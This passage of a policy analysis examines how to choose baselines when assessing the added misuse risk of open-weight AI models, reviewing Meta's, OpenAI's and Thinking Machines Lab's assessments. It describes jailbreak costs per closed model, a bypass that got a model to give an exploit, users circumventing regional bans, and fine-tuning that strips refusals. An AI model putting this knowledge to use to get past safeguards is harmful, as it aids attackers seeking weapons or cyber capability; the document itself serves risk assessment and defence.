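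Researchers have tried to keep their control groups from using AI. Active Site blocked AI services and AI search summaries on the devices and the network, and did not let participants use the study's tools outside the sessions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in its control group reported occasionally using AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries, but could not rule out that some participants used AI elsewhere.

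If a share c of the control group in effect has the model too, and benefits from it as much as the other group does, the measured difference shrinks to:

**(1 − c) × [V(search + M) − V(search)]**

Four AI users in a control group of 76 would reduce the measured gain by about 5% at most, and excluding them did not change Active Site's conclusions. If 40% of a control group used AI, a real gain of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. When the aim is to compare a model with search alone, such contamination makes the model look safer than it is.

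Blocking every AI feature creates a different problem, because it gives the control group a kind of search that few people still use. The trial then measures the effect of AI against something close to a pre-AI baseline. Leaving the summaries on measures what M adds to search as it exists today, which is closer to a post-AI baseline. Both comparisons are legitimate. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have experience of such trials, lists shifting baselines among the main difficulties in interpreting them.

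Active Site's control group was also more isolated than a real attacker would be. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they could not use email or messaging apps. A real attacker could ask other people or a commercial chatbot for help.

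## Which closed models can different attackers actually use?

Participants in Active Site's control group could not ask a commercial chatbot for help, though most real attackers can at least try. But a closed model may refuse their requests, its developer may ban them, or the service may be unavailable in their country. A closed model therefore belongs in an attacker's baseline only to the extent that the attacker can get help from it.

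To put this in the earlier notation, let C be a closed model, let K be the rest of the attacker's toolset, and let p be the chance that the attacker gets full use of C for the task. On average, releasing an open-weight model M then adds:

**p × [V(K + C + M) − V(K + C)] + (1 − p) × [V(K + M) − V(K)]**

Suppose M raises the chance of success from 11% to 12% for an attacker who has the closed model, and from 4% to 12% for one who doesn't.

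| Chance of full use of the closed model (invented figures) | What M adds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 point |
| 90% | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 7.3 points |
| 0% | 8 points |

OpenAI in effect assumed 100% when it compared its gpt-oss models with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse. In this example, that assumption gives the lowest figure for M, though it would give the highest if the two models were complements.

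The formula simplifies real access, which is rarely all or nothing. A closed model may help with the harmless-looking parts of a project and refuse the rest.

### What limits an attacker's use of a closed model

The first obstacle is that developers train closed models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect such requests and block the answer. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article in The Next Web, describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark on it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that was only a few months behind in ability, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Someone who simply asked Opus 4.7 for help with those cyber tasks would have got very little, however capable the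 model was.

A blocked user may still get an answer from an older model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its most capable public model at the time, classifiers redirected requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to the company's Opus models (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*). The right baseline for that user is an Opus model with its own safeguards, rather than Fable 5.1 or no model at all.

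Developers also watch for misuse that gets past the refusals. A risk report from Anthropic lists several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse, including monitoring after the fact, access controls, rewards for people who report flaws, and a rapid-response process. If the company identifies an attacker through monitoring, it can close the account. The attacker keeps any answers already received but has to regain access to get more.

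Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Forrester reports in *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* that Anthropic requires these checks for certain uses of Claude, and warns that some users may migrate in response. Attackers have more reason than most people to avoid a service that has identified them.

Price does little to stop an attacker who has a budget. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, $1,000 buys 25 million tokens, each a short word or part of one, not counting the charge for input. Running one of the largest open-weight models requires expensive hardware, so the closed service may well be cheaper for a small project.

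### Models released only to selected partners

Some closed models are out of reach for nearly everyone. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because it judged that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model for defensive work through a restricted programme (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

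Ordinary attackers could not open an account for Mythos Preview, so even a reliable way to bypass its refusals would not have helped them. Only someone inside a partner organisation, or someone able to steal a partner's access, could have used it. Both kinds of attacker became more plausible as the number of partners grew from about 50 to about 200, but neither justifies including the model in the baseline for every attacker.

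Including Mythos Preview in the baseline would distort decisions about open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues recommend only light testing for models well below the closed frontier. If an assessor had measured the frontier by Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, an open-weight model as capable as the best public closed model might have qualified for light testing. Yet that model would have given outsiders the same capabilities as the best model they could buy, without the refusals. Assessors can avoid this mistake by comparing a release only with models that the attacker in question could use.

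Restricted models still change the baseline by improving defences. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Once a software maker repairs a flaw and users install the update, an attacker with a later open-weight model can't exploit it. The benefit depends on how many repairs reach users, which the number of discoveries doesn't show.

Anthropic has since sold some models in two forms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and said the safeguards on its public models block "most cyber work". According to an Anthropic help page, organisations with enterprise or API accounts can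 apply for any level, while those on smaller plans are eligible for one, Defense Access. A baseline therefore has to name the model version and the kind of account, because "the best Claude model" alone doesn't specify what the attacker can do.

### How well safeguards hold

The best recent comparison of closed models' safeguards is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), from a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. The researchers tested four models under identical conditions. They broke known jailbreaks into components, built software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. They then estimated how much it would cost an attacker with the same software to find one.

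| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 across all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert who could learn from partial successes found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the figures also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which a real attacker would have to build or replace. They cover only the cost of finding a jailbreak, and the attacker must then keep an account open long enough to use it.

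FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the available frontier model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model will try another. In July 2026, strong safeguards kept attackers from using Fable 5, but an attacker with a few hundred dollars could probably have got substantial help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The baseline for a new open-weight model should therefore be what those two could do. If they were clearly less capable than Fable 5 at the task, using Fable 5 as the baseline would have understated the risk the release added.

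Assessors can't use a model's capability to judge how well it is protected. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Testers had jailbroken every system they examined, but for some models the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Davies attributed the increase to investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models.

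Developers can also repair a closed model after someone finds a bypass. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The classifier also made the model reject more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The episode shows how quickly a developer can respond to a known bypass, but the 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how many other bypasses remain.

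Developers can loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. By September, Anthropic was allowing Fable 5.1 users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them, so some of what had required a bypass in June was now permitted. Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic described its safeguards as just as strong as the previous model's (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If most of the newly allowed requests were harmless, attackers gained little, but an assessor should still retest the public version instead of reusing results from an earlier one.

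Open-weight models offer no comparable obstacle. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, were brittle under adversarial testing.

The baseline should give attackers some access to closed models because they can sometimes bypass the safeguards, but that access is unreliable because developers patch bypasses and ban accounts. If a developer has a 20% chance of catching and banning an attacker each week, the attacker has an 80% chance of finishing a one-week task but only an 11% chance of finishing a ten-week one. An open-weight model therefore adds more for long projects than for a few quick questions, even if a closed model would answer equally well.

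### What misuse reports show about access

Published cases confirm that attackers use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. AP's article on the report (*Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026) relays Anthropic's view that even people acting alone can now create threats that would not have been possible a year earlier.

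It is hard to estimate p from these cases. They include only people Anthropic caught, and it is unknown how many others succeeded unnoticed or gave up at the first refusal. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. It would help to know how long each group had access before the ban and how much useful help it received. Developers hold much of this information and could publish it as ranges without revealing how they detect misuse.

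### Regional bans and sanctions

Several US developers refuse to serve certain countries, but some users get around these bans. Anthropic's report includes five cases of biological research with possible weapons uses in which the users "circumvented controls" that block specific regions and disguised the purpose of their work (McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Fox Business, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, reported that some of the cases were linked to Iran. These users had access until Anthropic banned their accounts.

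Indirect access is difficult to prevent because the developer often doesn't deal with the final user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude through their cloud platforms, and a reseller or front company may buy access for someone else. According to Anthropic, organisations trying to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. A group that can run that many fake accounts can also replace a few banned ones.

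A developer may know little about its users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government lifted the restriction on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. Ordinary attackers could not use either model for almost three weeks, so neither belonged in their baseline during that period.

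Published weights are available in every country, but a sanctioned organisation still needs hardware to run them. Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they target the right chokepoints, and computing power is an obvious candidate. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could limit large-scale use and further training. It is less likely to stop a group that only needs to run one copy of a model, and it doesn't affect chips the group already owns.

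A sanctioned organisation without access to closed models can still search the web and download earlier open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its gain from a new release depends on how far the release surpasses those models.

A government's access also depends on whether it has capable AI developers at home. A Chinese intelligence service could plausibly obtain a Chinese company's model before the company publishes it, and publication would then add little to what the service can do. A sanctioned government with no comparable developer at home could gain a great deal from the same release.

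### Four tiers of attacker

Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four tiers according to what they can do with published weights:

- **Ordinary users** do not modify the weights. They rely on existing software, published jailbreaks and ready-made tools for avoiding refusals.
- **Skilled developers** can fine-tune or edit a model on a single powerful machine with public tools.
- **Professional teams** can carry out full fine-tuning, build agents around a model and optimise the whole system.
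- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

The tiers do not cover whether an attacker can use closed models. A sanctioned organisation could belong to any tier, and a novice in California has better legal access to Claude than a professional team in Tehran. A baseline has to record both the attacker's tier and their access to closed models. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

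| Attacker | Likely tier | Access to closed services | Ability to run and modify a very large open model | Existing in-house capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Ordinary user | Can subscribe, but meets refusals and may not get past the stronger ones | Low; depends on hosted services and on versions that others have modified | Little beyond search and public tools |
| Criminal group | Skilled developer or professional team | Can pay, replace banned accounts and choose poorly protected models | Moderate; can rent hardware and may hire expertise | Experience and attack tools, but no frontier model |
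| Sanctioned organisation | Any tier, depending on its resources | No legal access in many cases; indirect access is possible but unreliable | Varies; the weights are free, but hardware may be scarce | May employ specialists, but usually has no frontier model |
| State service | Well-resourced actor | Can afford indirect access, and friendly governments may have official access | High | Specialists, private tools and sometimes domestic models |

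Attackers in one tier can also benefit from the work of another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the result, so a novice's ability to modify the weights matters less than it seems. Tse and colleagues therefore want assessors to judge an open-weight release by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and to set lower capability thresholds than for a closed model. They reason that publication reaches all four tiers at once and can't be restricted to certain people.

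That approach gives a good estimate of what the released weights can do, but it doesn't determine which baseline to subtract. An assessor could find almost no added risk by testing M as a well-resourced attacker would use it and then subtracting what that attacker can already do with other tools. The gain could be much larger for a novice who downloads the same modified version.

### Which attacker's figure to report

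Suppose M is about as capable as the best public closed models and clearly better than earlier open ones. Its release might then affect different attackers attempting the same task in these ways.

| Attacker (invented figures) | Success without M | Success with M | What M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Criminal group | 10% | 13% | 3 points |
| Sanctioned organisation | 6% | 20% | 14 points |
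| State service with its own models | 60% | 61% | 1 point |

A developer could report the result for the attacker with the least access to existing tools. Here that is the sanctioned organisation, which gains 14 points. Reporting this figure prevents the developer from hiding a large effect behind the smaller gains of attackers who already have good alternatives. But someone nearly always has almost no tools, so most strong releases would look dangerous by this standard. The attacker with the least access may also lack the hardware or skill to use M, and the figure would then be small even if others gain a lot.

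Reporting the most dangerous attacker's result instead focuses attention on those who could do the most harm. If "most dangerous" means most capable, the reported figure is the state's 1 point, and almost any release will look acceptable as long as some state is ahead of it. "Most dangerous" could also mean having the most harmful combination of ability and intent. That attacker might be a sanctioned group willing to cause mass casualties, but intelligence agencies are better placed than AI developers to identify it.

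Reporting a separate figure for each attacker avoids both problems and makes disagreements easier to locate. A critic who thinks sanctioned groups already have reliable access to closed models can change the figure for those groups and keep the rest. However, this approach takes more work, the numbers are more uncertain, and a developer can still quote the smallest figure in public.

A release decision also applies to everyone, so someone eventually has to combine the rows. A simple average of 4.75 points describes none of the four attackers, so it is better to weight each row by the number of attempts and the damage a success would cause, as in Murray and colleagues' formula for expected harm. If novices made 50 attempts for every one by a sanctioned organisation, their 1-point gain would add 0.5 successes for every 0.14 added by the sanctioned organisation. The sanctioned organisation could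 still account for more of the added harm if each of its successes did at least four times as much damage as a novice's.

Separate figures are the most useful of the three options because either of the others can be calculated from them, while a single figure can't be broken down. They don't necessarily require a separate trial for each attacker. A developer could measure what M adds for people with no closed model, people with a public closed model and its safeguards, and people with a closed model that doesn't refuse. Assessors could then estimate how closely each attacker matches each condition, adjusting for differences in skill and hardware, and revise the estimates when a developer patches, restricts or withdraws a model.

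## What baselines have developers of open-weight models used?

Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have each published an assessment concluding that an open-weight release of theirs added little risk, but they used different baselines. In July 2024, Meta compared people using Llama 3 with people who had only the internet. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with one of its own closed models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, compared its Inkling models mainly with the open models people could already download.

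### Llama 3 and the internet baseline

Meta ran two uplift studies. In the one on chemical and biological weapons, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional attack. The baseline teams had only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3. Meta found no significant uplift from the model.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports a study in which Meta tested Llama 3 405B, the largest version of Llama 3, on 62 of its employees. Half were experts in offensive security and half were technical staff without that expertise. For the baseline, everyone spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different exercise with a search engine and the model. The researchers recorded which of four phases of an attack each person completed and how long each phase took. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly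 better with the model.

Because everyone used the model in the second hour, the study can't separate its effect from the effects of practice and tiredness. If people improved with practice, the model's measured effect includes some of that improvement, which makes the lack of uplift more convincing. If they were tired, the model may have helped more than the results show. A group that spent both hours without the model would have made it possible to separate these effects.

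The novices were also more skilled than most beginners, since Meta accepted only people who were familiar with a Linux terminal. With 31 people in each half, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement only if it was at least half as large as the typical spread in people's individual changes. Meta had scheduled 85 people, but more than a quarter did not complete both sessions, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

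Meta would have gotten different results with other baselines. It described Llama 3 405B as competitive with the best closed models of the time, so a comparison with those models would have shown little gain in ability. A comparison with earlier open models might have shown a large gain, because Meta trained Llama 3 405B with almost fifty times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B. The internet is the most cautious of the three baselines if Llama 3 substitutes for other models, but not if it complements them.

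### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI published its assessment of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), on August 5, 2025. The paper criticises earlier developers for estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, citing Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as examples. Attackers who have the weights can train the refusals away, so the released model's refusal rate may not apply to the version they use. The criticism is only partly fair to Meta, which also ran uplift studies that measured what people achieved.

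Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. This attacker roughly corresponds to a professional team in the four tiers proposed by Tse and colleagues.

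OpenAI simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss with its own most effective methods, which few outsiders could match. However, its assumptions left out some plausible ways for the model to become more dangerous. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

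For the malicious fine-tuning, the researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to raise its ability in two areas, training one version on biology with a web browser and another on cybersecurity exercises with a browser and a command line.

An attacker might also try to restore knowledge that OpenAI left out of gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the model's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To see whether the halving made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology tests, which suggests that restoring the data would not bring a quick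 gain, but the researchers did not try restoring it.

### What OpenAI compared gpt-oss with

Wallace and colleagues chose three open-weight models as comparators: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a stand-in for an open model with a browser and some further training. If Perplexity added something that an attacker could not reproduce, this comparator would overstate what people could do with the open weights. But an attacker could use the service itself, so it still belongs in a baseline that includes closed tools.

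The researchers used OpenAI's o3 as the closed model for comparison. For biology, they used a helpful-only version to approximate what attackers might get from the public version through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This effectively assumes that every attacker has full use of o3.

OpenAI had a more capable closed model at the time, ChatGPT Agent, which it had released in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology, a level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Using o3 was more cautious, because a model is less likely to look harmless when compared with a weaker baseline. It was probably also more realistic, since a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent would not have reflected the safeguards OpenAI had added.

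Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, reasoning that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. That could also be a reason to give total risk more weight, since a developer who misjudges it can't correct the mistake.

### What gpt-oss added in biology

The researchers ran four biology tests of their own. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, worked with them on four more.

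| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Significantly better |
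| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models. Without fine-tuning or a browser, its lead was even smaller, and on most tests some other open model matched or nearly matched its score. Asking gpt-oss each question many times and taking its most common answer did not raise its scores.

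The TroubleshootingBench result fits this conclusion least well. Experts wrote its questions from protocols they had used that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on this test even before the malicious fine-tuning. If troubleshooting is one of the hardest steps for an attacker, a lead there could matter more than several ties elsewhere. The invented model B above likewise helped an attacker more than a model with a better average did. However, the test is only a harmless proxy and used just 52 questions.

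By contrast, the 3-to-5-point lead on SecureBio's tests could be due to chance. Three of the four tests had 200, 101 and 70 questions. If each question is marked right or wrong and the models score around 60%, their average scores would have to differ by about 6 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, even if the fourth test were perfectly precise. Comparing the models question by question might detect a smaller difference.

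SecureBio also tested only one of the three open-weight comparators, DeepSeek. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside evidence can't show whether gpt-oss was ahead of the best open model when it was released. Kimi K2 had matched gpt-oss on the test of practical knowledge, so gpt-oss's lead over the best open model may have been smaller than its lead over DeepSeek.

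### Why the cybersecurity result has no open baseline

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not measure what it added beyond the open-weight models already available. They used the public version of o3, which refused just 0.7% of the time on these tests. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level.

In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints, so these tests could not show differences between the models. This is the reverse of the saturation problem, in which every model passes. The zeros are more useful as evidence about absolute risk, since they suggest that none of the models could carry out such an attack unaided. However, a model able to solve a third of all such scenarios would still have about a 13% chance of failing all five if they were chosen at random.

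Fine-tuning helped much less than in biology. gpt-oss's score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on good approaches too early.

Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than 4 percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them by repetition alone. That many attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

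### Which way does unequal elicitation bias the result?

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as possible but did not do the same for the baseline models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Real attackers could fine-tune any of the four, so a fair comparison would have required fine-tuning them all in the same way.

Let m be the new model's score as released and r the score of an existing open model. Let g and h be what fine-tuning would add to each. OpenAI's method and the fair comparison then give:

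**measured lead = (m + g) − r**

**lead with equal treatment = (m + g) − (r + h)**

The measured lead is too large by h, which can't be negative because an attacker whose fine-tuning made a model worse would use the original. OpenAI's unequal treatment of the models therefore made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was.

| Which model gets fine-tuning (invented figures) | New model | Existing model | Measured lead |
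|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| New model only, as in OpenAI's study | 58 | 49 | 9 |
| Both | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| Existing model only | 50 | 56 | −6 |

The bias runs against the developer's own model, so it strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing open models. Wallace and colleagues similarly say that most differences in the test conditions probably favoured gpt-oss. The bias would be more worrying in the last row, where a developer compares its own model as released with already fine-tuned versions of rival models.

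It is hard to say how much fine-tuning would have raised the other models' scores (h). Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to browsing and the removal of refusals, and the other models already had some of that help. The researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past their refusals on the long-answer test, and DeepSeek had a browser on SecureBio's tests. Fine-tuning therefore had less to add to their scores, but gpt-oss's leads were also small. If fine-tuning had raised DeepSeek's average on SecureBio's tests by 4 points, gpt-oss would have gone from leading by 3 to 5 points to somewhere between 1 point behind and 1 point ahead.

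The comparison with o3 has the opposite bias. OpenAI reasonably didn't fine-tune o3 maliciously, since attackers don't have its weights. But it used a helpful-only version of o3 in the biology tests, which probably understated what gpt-oss added for anyone who can't get past o3's refusals.

OpenAI may also have underestimated g, the gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss itself. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that they used fairly simple software around the model. Better methods would widen gpt-oss's lead only if they improved it more than other open models, which the researchers did not test. They also did not count other reasons attackers might prefer gpt-oss, such as its being easier to run or making fewer things up.

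Unequal treatment also leads to an underestimate of absolute risk. If nobody has fine-tuned the existing models, their scores don't show how much an attacker could already do with them. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without a clear increase from any one release. Developers would need to elicit the older models' full capabilities to know how close the risk already is to that level.

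### What the outside review covered

OpenAI used o3 both as a baseline, because it showed what attackers might already be able to do, and as a limit on absolute risk, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. By OpenAI's reasoning, if fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was below that level too.

Outsiders can't fully check the second step. METR notes that o3 was close to the High threshold in biology and had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four tests except ProtocolQA, so METR paid particular attention to how well gpt-oss did on that test. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level and was still not satisfied after seeing the published study. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them.

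METR's review improved the tests. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran every model on the new version. It also trained gpt-oss on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA, though the model still fell short of the expert baseline. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, on the criteria for High capability, only partly addressed.

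METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request and says the edit did not change its conclusions.

In the original study, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version published at a conference in 2026, they instead wrote that the results had led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited. Test scores alone cannot support this claim, because capability is only one part of expected harm.

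OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It applied the original assessment to them because it had not trained them on any additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is a reasonable argument about what the new models can do, but the comparison with other models still covers only the alternatives available in the summer of 2025.

### Inkling and the open-weight baseline

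Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) explains that neither was among the most capable models available, so the company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the models itself and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the tests included versions of the model with their refusals suppressed. Like OpenAI, the company therefore did not rely only on the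 model as released.

It published much less of the evidence. The model card has no scores for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk and doesn't define "material". It also doesn't mention any fine-tuning of the comparison models, so readers can't tell whether Inkling's assessment has the same bias as OpenAI's.

The card does compare Inkling with five other open-weight models on general benchmarks. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line environment, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Such results support the claim that Inkling was not the most capable open model, but they are only indirect evidence about misuse. In the card's refusal tests, Inkling scored 78% on one set of adversarial prompts, more than any of the other open models, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. Attackers can remove refusals, so this difference matters mainly for people who use the models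 unmodified.

Thinking Machines Lab called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It went further than OpenAI by also considering whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, ease of customisation, or accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. Any of these could add risk even if a model is no more capable than its rivals.

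Accessibility needs to be considered separately from ability, as Inkling-Small illustrates. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the model scores 40% on a broad index of AI ability, against 41% for Inkling, and does slightly better on several programming tests. But a compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on one high-end Nvidia B300 chip, while the compressed version of Inkling needs four. Judged on general ability alone, Inkling-Small adds nothing to what Inkling already offered, but the number of attempted attacks could rise if more attackers can afford to run it.

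Audio was another possible source of added risk. Inkling's card gives no audio scores for other open models. The Inkling-Small card includes one, MiMo V2.5, which scored 30.4% on an audio test where Inkling-Small scored 54.9% and Inkling 56.6%. The gap shows that a model in line with its rivals on most tasks can be well ahead on one, and an assessor would then need to ask whether that ability helps an attacker. The test covers ordinary audio tasks, so it does not show that the Inkling models are more dangerous. Thinking Machines Lab also tested harmful prompts in text, images and audio, and reported results in line with other open-weight models.

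The company's argument also depends on how well defenders are prepared. The company proposes widening access in stages, for example by first offering a model through a monitored service, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. This treats defences as part of the baseline, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended, so a model that is too dangerous to release today may become safer to release once defenders have repaired the flaws it could exploit.

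In November, Thinking Machines Lab applied this approach to its next model, Inkling 2 Small. It first offered the model only through its own service and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, once external safety testing was complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). That order lets the company act on the results before losing control of the weights. But a week gives defenders little time to prepare, and announcing a date before the tests had finished made it more awkward for the company to change course.

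### What other developers have published

OpenAI's approach did not become a common standard. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run unpublished tests, but outsiders can't check which baseline, if any, they used. Transformer also criticises assessments that a developer bases on its own framework and a changing target, without external oversight. METR's review of gpt-oss partly answers the point about oversight, since outsiders influenced the tests but not the decision.

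Several other companies have used Moonshot's models as baselines. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Reflection used Kimi K3 as the baseline for its small planning trial. Developers who justify releases by comparison with Moonshot's models need to know how dangerous those models are after fine-tuning, whether or not Moonshot has tested this.

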